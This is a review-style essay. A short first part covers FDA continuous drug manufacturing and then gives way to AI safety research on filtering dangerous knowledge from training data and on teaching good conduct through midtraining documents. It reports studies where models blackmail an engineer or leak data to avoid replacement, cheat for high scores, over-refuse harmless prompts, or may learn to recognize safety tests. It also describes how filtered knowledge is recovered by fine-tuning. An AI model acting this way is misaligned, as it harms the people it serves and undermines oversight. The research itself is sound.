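In 2014, the FDA's drug center set up the Emerging Technology Program to help companies settle such questions by discussing a new technology with a team of FDA specialists before they submit an application. Van Arnum (2026), in *The State of the State*, describes how a technology later "graduates" from the program, with the team training the agency's ordinary reviewers to take over. Continuous direct compression, in which a line mixes powders and presses them into tablets without making granules first, entered the program in 2015 and graduated in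 2021.

This should reduce the burden on the first company to use a technology, and reduce it even more for those that follow. But early talks can't guarantee how a reviewer will later judge an application, as the company with the new glass vials discovered. At the 2020 workshop, Kelvin Lee of the biological drug manufacturing institute and Patrick Swann of Amgen suggested that the FDA publish more about the technologies the team was considering, so that other companies could learn from talks they hadn't taken part in. Lee's institute tries to share the risk of going first by having its members develop and test new equipment together.

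Companies told Stelios Tsinontides, an FDA official, that they feared continuous manufacturing would delay their launches, complicate later changes and attract stricter inspections. BioPharm International's *The Manufacturing Edge on Path to Market* reports that he responded by starting an audit of the agency's records. By the start of 2022, the FDA had approved six applications for tablets or other solid oral drugs made by continuous manufacturing. The auditors compared these drugs with 134 similar products made in batches.

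According to the FDA, the continuous products were approved nine months faster on average and reached the market 12 months sooner after filing. An FDA speaker at a workshop held by USP, which sets quality standards for medicines, said this was worth an estimated $171m to $537m in early revenue. However, four of the six products had Breakthrough Therapy status, which speeds up the review of promising drugs for serious diseases. The companies behind all six applications had also talked to the Emerging Technology Program before filing. The audit therefore can't show that continuous manufacturing itself made approval faster.

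The products also reached the market three months faster after approval, and the technology is a more plausible cause of this difference. A company that makes its drug in batches often has to install and validate larger equipment before it can sell at full scale, whereas a continuous line can increase output by running longer.

The evidence on later changes is thin. The auditors searched the companies' annual reports for the phrase "manufacturing process change" and didn't find it in any report for the five products made only by continuous manufacturing. For 114 batch products, they found 21 reports of a process change. Even if those reports came from 21 different products, five batch products picked at random would have a 36% chance of showing no change. The sixth continuous product is more informative because the same company also made it in batches. Its reports contained the phrase five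 times, and only one of those concerned the continuous process. This comparison rules out differences between companies, but it covers only one product.

Inspections did turn out to be harder for plants using continuous manufacturing. FDA inspectors found more process-related problems at these plants, mainly in how companies supervised and controlled the process. The agency suggests that inspectors may have paid more attention to these plants because they were new. The companies may also have been less skilled at running unfamiliar equipment. The inspection results suggest that Riley Myers, a presenter at the USP workshop, went a little too far in saying that there were no regulatory barriers to continuous manufacturing, "only potentially perceived ones".

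### Are the adopters just better manufacturers?

A similar problem affects any attempt to measure whether quality by design makes better drugs. Companies choose whether to use it, and the ones that do may already have had better engineers, newer plants and more money. If their products later have fewer defects, the method may not be the reason.

Across the 494 medicines in the European data, small and medium-sized companies used quality by design less often than larger ones. They used it for four of their 31 medicines (13%), while larger companies used it for 147 of their 463 (32%). Among the larger companies, ter Horst and colleagues found no clear tendency for some to use the method more than others. The 104 products with full applications came from 50 companies, so the method wasn't confined to a few unusually good manufacturers.

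The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A company might save quality by design for its most difficult products, which would make the method look less effective than it is. Comparing products within the same company would remove some of these differences, and following a product before and after a switch would remove more. According to the engineering society ISPE, the FDA approved the first switch of an existing drug from batch to continuous manufacturing in 2016, a year after it first approved a new application using continuous manufacturing. If companies published their failure rates before and after such switches, others could judge the benefit much better than they can from the audit.

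By December 2025 the FDA had accepted 72 continuous manufacturing projects into the Emerging Technology Program and approved 17 applications, according to Van Arnum. An accepted project shows only that a company is interested, and some of these companies may still be developing their products. Even so, 17 approvals is a modest total ten years after the first.

Mathematical models that monitor or control production are at a similar stage. *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency found at least 15 approved applications with such models between 2012 and 2025, from only eight companies. Eleven of the applications involved continuous manufacturing. The FDA approved 12 of the 15 before its deadline, and the other three were late for reasons unrelated to the models, so there is no sign that the models delayed approval.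 Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official who helped start this effort there, called the total progress "but still an outlier". He wanted more work on bringing the technology to generic drugs, whose makers have the least money to spend on it.

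## Does removing dangerous knowledge from training data work, and what does it cost?

In published experiments with models of up to about 7 billion parameters, filtering dangerous subjects out of the training text has usually lowered test scores on those subjects, required little computation and done little measurable harm to other abilities. Its main weakness is that the knowledge can come back. Some filtered models relearned a subject after very little extra training, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt.

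### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that screens training data for biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They used the topics of WMDP as a safer stand-in for real weapons information. WMDP is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The filter first searches every document for keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the WMDP topics. This search takes very little compute. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training data.

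The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. It estimates the probability that a document covers an unwanted topic, and the filter removes every document whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

The threshold is hard to choose because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones while flagging 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it removes 950 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and almost 20,000 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it might catch 990 dangerous documents but also remove 60,000 harmless ones.

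O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A weaker filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96%. The team filled the gap left by that midtraining removal with documents that the search had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still train on about as much science. They also used a little of each filtered model's text twice, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

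### What the filtered models knew

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. Before comparing them, it had to improve the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original biology questions, and the team had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, it scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

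Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can't force people to use a classifier with a downloaded model or stop them from fine-tuning it, which means training it further on text they choose. Safeguards added in post-training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles undid the post-training safeguard used for comparison, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

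O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power, noting that the WMDP materials cost more than $200,000 to create. That cost would stop many amateurs, but probably not a well-funded group. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same filtered models and found that a different attack could eliminate their advantage over the unfiltered model.

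### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic has since decided against relying on filtering, but it published an experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful capabilities, measured on questions from WMDP. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%, a difference of only 2.9 percentage points. But each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score 25%. The researchers therefore counted only the part of each score above 25%:

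unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7

filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8

reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

This way of counting is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

The two experiments used different tests, so their results don't show which filter was better. O'Brien and colleagues covered only biology and deliberately removed too much. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic covered four kinds of weapon and picked a threshold that caused no significant loss on tests of harmless subjects. Their unfiltered model had learned little about these weapons, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. They describe the model only as medium-sized, don't give the share of text they removed, and left resistance to fine-tuning for later work. Neither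 team measured whether its model could help a person do harm.

A filter can do well on test documents and still fail on real training data, as Anthropic found when choosing a classifier. Chen and colleagues compared six methods on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best. It was too expensive to run on all the training text, so the team tried a two-step filter that combined it with a much smaller classifier. The model trained on that filter's output scored slightly higher on knowledge of the weapons than the model trained on unfiltered text. The small classifier alone worked better than the two-step filter. The team discovered the problem only by pretraining a model, and suspects that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents.

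### Filtering passages instead of documents

If a newspaper article about a drought contains two sentences about a disease, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters only the relevant tokens. In one version, the model could still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them. Because the models were too small to have dangerous abilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

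The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering was more effective in larger models. At the largest size, the model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. The model with document filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology, but not at other subjects.

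Models can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered from their training data, though some researchers had worried that a model must know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that changes its filter therefore can't assume that post-training will work as before.

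Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. Deliberately mislabeling a small share of tokens made the filter much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier, but it makes the model worse at everything else.

### Modules that a developer can remove

If a developer filters virology out of the training data, vaccine researchers lose it along with everyone else, unless the developer pretrains a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that avoids the second run. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, it predicts the text using both its general weights and the virology module. The training program always updates the module but updates the general weights only some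 of the time, so most of the virology ends up in the module. The developer can later delete the module from the public version and keep it for a vetted laboratory.

In their most realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each of these four subjects had its own module, which could be kept or deleted, so one training run produced 16 configurations. The researchers compared five of them with models trained separately on filtered data. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and training the five filtered models took five times as much computing as the single run.

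GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did when half of the training data had no labels. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through, because they had trained on the unlabeled text about those subjects. GRAM still stored much of what it learned from such text in the right module. This could be a large practical advantage, since nobody can label web text perfectly.

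GRAM matched filtering at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the effect of removing virology, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, grew with size. Larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out. The team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-weight model scored unexpectedly high on virology with the module on, which the team attributes to its training settings. All the scores measure how well the models predict text. The fine-tuning test in the larger experiments used only about half a million tokens, and nobody has yet shown how to put a GRAM model through post-training.

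Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The researchers expect the added complexity could put developers off. A simpler alternative is to filter the data, pretrain one model, and train a small add-on for each sensitive subject. This did about as well as GRAM in most of their tests, though the add-ons worked badly together. It would probably be easier to introduce because it doesn't change the base model's structure.

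### How easily the knowledge comes back

Later experiments were less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance* about whether filtering withstands fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and largely kept their performance on other tasks. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest models.

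In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering more durable. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them in one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. It was only slightly worse at predicting general text. But the method changes the training procedure as well as the data, so a developer would have more to test before using it in a large run.

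| Study | Largest model | Removed subject | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Weapons-related biology | Resisted about 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Recovered for about $80 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medicine | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with reverse training | 1 billion | Medicine | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens |

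The figures of 0.10 million and 300 million tokens come from studies that measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model could probably get much of the way there by learning their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which take longer to learn. A model that has recovered by Glarou and Jaggi's measure may still be a poor source of medical advice.

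Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied relearning in models with up to 7 billion weights. They withheld training material for skills such as responding to check in chess, then later trained the models on it. The chess models reached the target score with less than 1% of the training tokens needed from scratch, or up to 7.5% counting a short warm-up on other data. Relearning also took less training as a model improved at everything else. A 7-billion-weight model regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

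None of these models is close to frontier size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a research review, cites a 2025 finding that one version of filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, a more capable open-weight model from OpenAI.

### Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

Experiments give some support to the Frontier Model Forum's objection that the same biology is useful to both attackers and vaccine developers. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, filtering out medicine also made models of every size worse at biology questions.

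Finer filters help somewhat because removing a passage loses less useful knowledge than removing a whole document. Developers could also give trusted users a model that still has the knowledge, as GRAM would allow. Neither approach helps if the dangerous skill and the useful one are the same. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step toward both fixing it and exploiting it. Roland and colleagues accept that for some subjects, cleanly separating the two may be impossible, whatever the method.

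The evidence that filtering does little harm also comes mostly from exam questions and text prediction. A filter could preserve a model's knowledge of college biology but still remove knowledge that a working virologist needs. A developer with many scientific customers therefore has good reason to want tests written by specialists before adopting a filter.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which appear in few documents, than for general tendencies. Other researchers have trained models without toxic text and sometimes found them easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. The success of filtering out virology knowledge is therefore weak evidence that filtering out text about how AI systems behave would work.

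### Models may work out or look up what is missing

A capable model might deduce the removed knowledge from what remains. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without any checks. In 65% to 68% of games, when these models first encountered a check, the legal reply they ranked highest was the one the player had made. For models trained on complete games, the figure was 68% to 71%, so general knowledge of chess had almost made up for the missing examples.

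But a related model, which was never trained to predict replies to check, gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. It could tell good replies from bad ones but had not learned that it had to reply. Dangerous subjects probably also vary in how much a model can infer without training on them. A model may infer a general principle from harmless science, but it can't easily deduce an experimental result nobody could have predicted.

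Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. Suppose developers use five times as much computing each year. If a filter multiplies the computing needed to learn a subject by 30, as document filtering did in Rathi and Radford's largest models, it would delay the capability by about two years. A factor of 7,000 would delay it by about five and a half years. These delays are only illustrations, because the factor grew with model size and nobody has measured it in a frontier model.

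Rathi and Radford acknowledge that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a web search. They argue that such a model would have to reason at length about the task, which would give a classifier more to detect if it monitored that reasoning. This is a good argument for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but monitoring offers little protection once someone has downloaded the weights, because that person can switch it off.

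An easier way around filtering is to let the model look up what it is missing. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The researchers point out that a person with a search engine could find the same papers, so the model may add little. That seems too optimistic if the model can explain a paper to a beginner and help apply it.

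A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the dangerous text. A company that runs its own model can control which documents the model retrieves, so retrieval of dangerous text is a more serious problem for open-weight models.

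### What filtering costs

The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 14% of the 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues needed for a model of the same size. This percentage is much higher than the first, probably because filtering leaves the chips idle for much of the time. Both percentages fall as models grow, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also rises with the number of weights. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, 0.83% becomes about 0.08%.

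Testing a filter costs more than running it. Anthropic's two-step filter looked good until the team pretrained a model on its output, so a developer needs to pretrain at least one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data to compare them. Each model costs about $40,000 at 6.9 billion weights, a small sum for a frontier developer. Several studies found that filtering has a larger relative effect in larger models, so tests on small models probably show the direction of the effect fairly well. They are less informative about side effects, because O'Brien and colleagues left out instruction training, and Rathi and Radford used only simple versions of post-training.

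The ease of relearning, which is a weakness against attackers, makes filtering less risky for the developer. If a filter removes something valuable, the developer can train the model on the missing text later instead of starting again. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient. In the earlier worked example, a developer had to refuse an untested method with a 5% chance of causing an $800m loss. If it could repair the damage for $50m, the expected value in millions of dollars would be:

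20 − 5 − (0.05 × 50) = +12.5

The developer should then adopt the method even without a pilot. Skipping the pilot works only if the developer notices what is missing and still has the removed text. If a filter made the model slightly worse at reasoning in general, the damage would be much harder to diagnose and repair.

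## Does teaching good conduct before post-training work, and what does it cost?

Instead of removing text, a developer can add text that shows good conduct, such as stories in which an AI lets its owners switch it off. Adding such text has greatly changed how small research models answer questions about AI conduct. Results with more capable models are mixed and depend on later training. The computing costs little, but some versions of the method have lowered models' scores on ordinary tests, and a team at Google spent weeks on attempts that failed.

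### Where a model gets its expectations

When a base model continues a text about an AI that is going to be replaced, it draws on similar texts in its training data, including a lot of science fiction in which the AI fights back. Post-training teaches the assistant to behave better, but it can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may still act like the AIs in those stories. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the model's developers and users.

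Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported preliminary evidence for this idea. In their experiments, training on documents that discuss whether Claude cheats to get a high score, but contain no examples of cheating, could make cheating more or less common. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a staged dilemma when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have applied partly to a character called Claude rather than to AIs in general.

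Attempts to deal with this during pretraining go back to Korbak and colleagues (2023), who marked training text by how well it matched human preferences. Their models still learned from the bad text, but also learned to distinguish it from good text. These models, which had only about 100 million weights, produced less toxic text than models corrected by fine-tuning.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion weights. A classifier scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Another model rewrote the moderately harmful pages to add context, for example by turning a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. It turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.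 The team also scattered a warning marker through harmful text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure can drop any continuation that seems likely to lead to that marker.

After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the team trained them further on school math problems, which have nothing to do with safety:

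| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after math training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Removing harmful pages without replacing them made the model slightly less safe. This supports what O'Brien and colleagues suspected, that filtering works better for facts than for general tendencies. The last step in the table is a big improvement, but the search procedure works on several possible answers at once, so every answer would take more computation.

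Some of the safety may also come from refusing too many harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in such refusals on their own test. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own small models did. When they post-trained the same base model themselves, it refused only 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded.

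*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, compared models that received such measures from the beginning, after 20% or 60% of the training text, or never. Until the measures started, each model trained only on safe pages. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest. With the search procedure, starting at the beginning was generally best, although later starts held up better against one kind of optimized attack. A developer would therefore need to know how it will run the finished model before choosing when to start. The measures did not visibly reduce ability. The model that had them from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for the one that never had them.

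A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a very small model and a set of invented drugs. The researchers removed every statement about how to cause a harmful effect but kept statements about side effects. From "drug B leads to heart failure", the model could infer that drug B is a way to cause heart failure, and a simple attack got a harmful answer 31% of the time. Removing the statements about side effects too almost eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Inserting a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", at regular intervals in the training text cut the attack's success rate to 8% and kept accuracy at 75%.

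### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested the simplest form of synthetic document training. They compared a model trained on ordinary text with three others. One had almost no text about AI in its training data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. In each one, an AI faces a choice, and the text explains why the AI rejects the alternative.

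The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Questions used to write the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
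| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had written about 2,800 documents showing the right choice for each of those questions. The other questions are a better test because the model had seen no documents based on them, and its misaligned choices there still fell from 40% to 6%. But these questions had the same format and covered similar dangers, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

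Much of the difference survived post-training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%. However, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, when it should have been worse if models simply imitated the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about misbehavior may make it easier to correct in post-training.

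Most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents after midtraining, by training the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Both figures are above 9%, probably because the models didn't have the extra instruction. The paper calls this stage the last 1% of base training, though it is closer to 0.2% by token count. The full run took about 20,000 H100-hours. At the same rate, the extra stage would take roughly 40 H100-hours and cost about $80.

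The models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. The model that saw the examples throughout training fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. The models that saw them only late in training avoided most of that loss but fell from 53% to 47% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the paper describes the MMLU results as largely unchanged. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the team couldn't afford to repeat the runs. A frontier developer would want to find out before adopting the method, because losing four points could put it behind its competitors.

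### OpenAI's test on a more capable model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy of the base model on about 340 million tokens of good examples and another on the same amount of bad examples, while a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on math, coding and other reasoning problems, without any safety training.

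On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all the scores were higher. In ordinary conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third model. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example by writing code or handling files, their average scores did not differ significantly. The documents had no measurable effect on how well the models answered science questions or did competitive programming.

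The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found an effect on questions close to the documents. Tice and colleagues didn't test their models as agents because the models weren't capable enough, so the effect might have disappeared in those tests too. Their post-training included 150,000 safety conversations and no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which may have helped preserve the effect. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That can't be the whole explanation, since 500 million were enough in the late version of the smaller model, but a more capable model might need more.

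OpenAI also suggests that reading about alignment, good or bad, makes the subject more prominent for the model and helps it learn from later training. This would fit the surprisingly good result that Tice and colleagues got from bad examples. But the documents might also teach a model to recognize safety tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behavior in real use.

### Does it help to start earlier?

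OpenAI chose late training partly because it is easier to try safely, but acknowledged that the effects of earlier training might last longer. Minder and colleagues found some evidence that they do, using models with 3 billion weights. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the training documents. In the comments, an assistant reacts to the text according to a written set of values. One model was trained on the comments from the beginning of pretraining, and another only at the end.

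On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model that started training on comments early chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the one that started late. The late version did no better than a model trained without comments. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the advantage was only about 4 points, so small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early. Starting late was as good or slightly better for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

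These results are hard to reconcile with the nearly equal figures of 13.2% and 15.2% that Tice and colleagues found, most likely because their questions were closer to the documents. Teaching good conduct late may be enough for familiar problems but not for new ones. However, starting early reduced risky choices much less when the post-training conversations were in a different style from the comments. Nobody has tested whether the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning, and a developer that wanted it would have to commit to the method at the beginning of its most expensive run.

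### Explaining the reasons to a finished base model

Researchers use "midtraining" for two different procedures. Minder and colleagues mixed their late comments with ordinary text in the last stage of training the base model. OpenAI trained a finished base model on documents in an extra stage. Anthropic's experiments also add such a stage, including the one with "midtraining" in its name.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that discuss its specification, the developer's written description of how it should behave, and then fine-tune it as usual. In one experiment, the documents determined what two models learned from identical conversations that taught them to prefer cream cheese to Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that explained such preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained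 them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options when asked about art or transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The researchers then tested whether this could prevent misconduct. In the test, a model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Training on the documents before fine-tuning reduced the average rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion weights and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%. The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60.

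In the second model, that advantage disappeared after enough fine-tuning on conversations with reasoning. By then, misconduct was close to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods. A frontier developer that already does a great deal of post-training may therefore gain much less than these figures suggest.

Working with Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and added stories about AIs that behave admirably. In the main test, the model receives information that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. Results kept improving as they added documents, up to the largest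 amount tested, about 350 million tokens.

The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, while most of the effect in OpenAI's test did not. Two differences between the tests could each explain this. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, while OpenAI's taught only reasoning skills. OpenAI's documents were also mostly about fictional AIs in particular predicaments, while Anthropic's described the character of the model it was training and explained the reasons for its values. Anthropic has since used such documents in production models.

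A blackmail rate of 19% is still far too high, and Kutasov and colleagues got a better result from a small amount of post-training. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This reduced misconduct from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three staged situations. The two results aren't directly comparable because the starting rates differ, and the researchers found that the methods work best together. Still, a developer could reasonably try the conversations first.

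### Google's trial on Gemini

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind described a similar attempt on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. They wrote forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits, trained the model on them, then fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed those traits. Fine-tuning improved results on all four safety tests. Training on the documents improved results on most of the tests, and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. The model's abilities stayed roughly the same.

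Before the documents produced a positive result, the team spent many weeks of staff time on them and often made the model much less capable. Early versions of the model could name the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers think it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to chat, and to have a model criticize and rewrite every document. They didn't test these changes separately, so another developer can't be sure which ones matter.

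Some problems showed up only across many examples. The team once wrote conversations in which the model asks for clarification when a request is vague. Each looked sensible, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Too often, a character in the documents criticized Gemini and then realized that Gemini had been right. The team eventually built a tool that searches a whole dataset for such patterns before training.

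### How easily later training overrides the lesson

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, investigated when the documents stop working. They gave models with up to 110 billion weights an invented job, assigning crews to trading ships. A model could either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

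Then they repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the cheapest crew was the right answer and the charter's choice was wrong. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. This is a little less surprising because those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which approach to prefer. But real post-training data probably contains many accidental examples of this kind, such as a task that rewards cutting corners. The altered model also talked about the charter as approvingly as before, so a developer that only chatted with it wouldn't have noticed the change.

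The documents were also not very effective at teaching rules that fine-tuning left out. In another experiment, fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. The effect shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents. In a different model, replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduced the documents' effect from 34 percentage points to 8.

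This helps explain the earlier disagreement. The documents helped most when later training supported the same values, as it did at Anthropic, and least when it didn't, as at OpenAI. Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments once, in a simple setting, and expect developers to have better methods than the published ones. Even so, a developer should test the documents together with the post-training it plans to use.

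### What the method costs

Writing the documents is cheap. At $1 per million tokens, the roughly 11 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues generated would cost $11,000, and the 340 million that OpenAI used would cost $340. Having a stronger model rewrite each document several times would multiply these costs, but they would still be tiny compared with the budget of a frontier training run.

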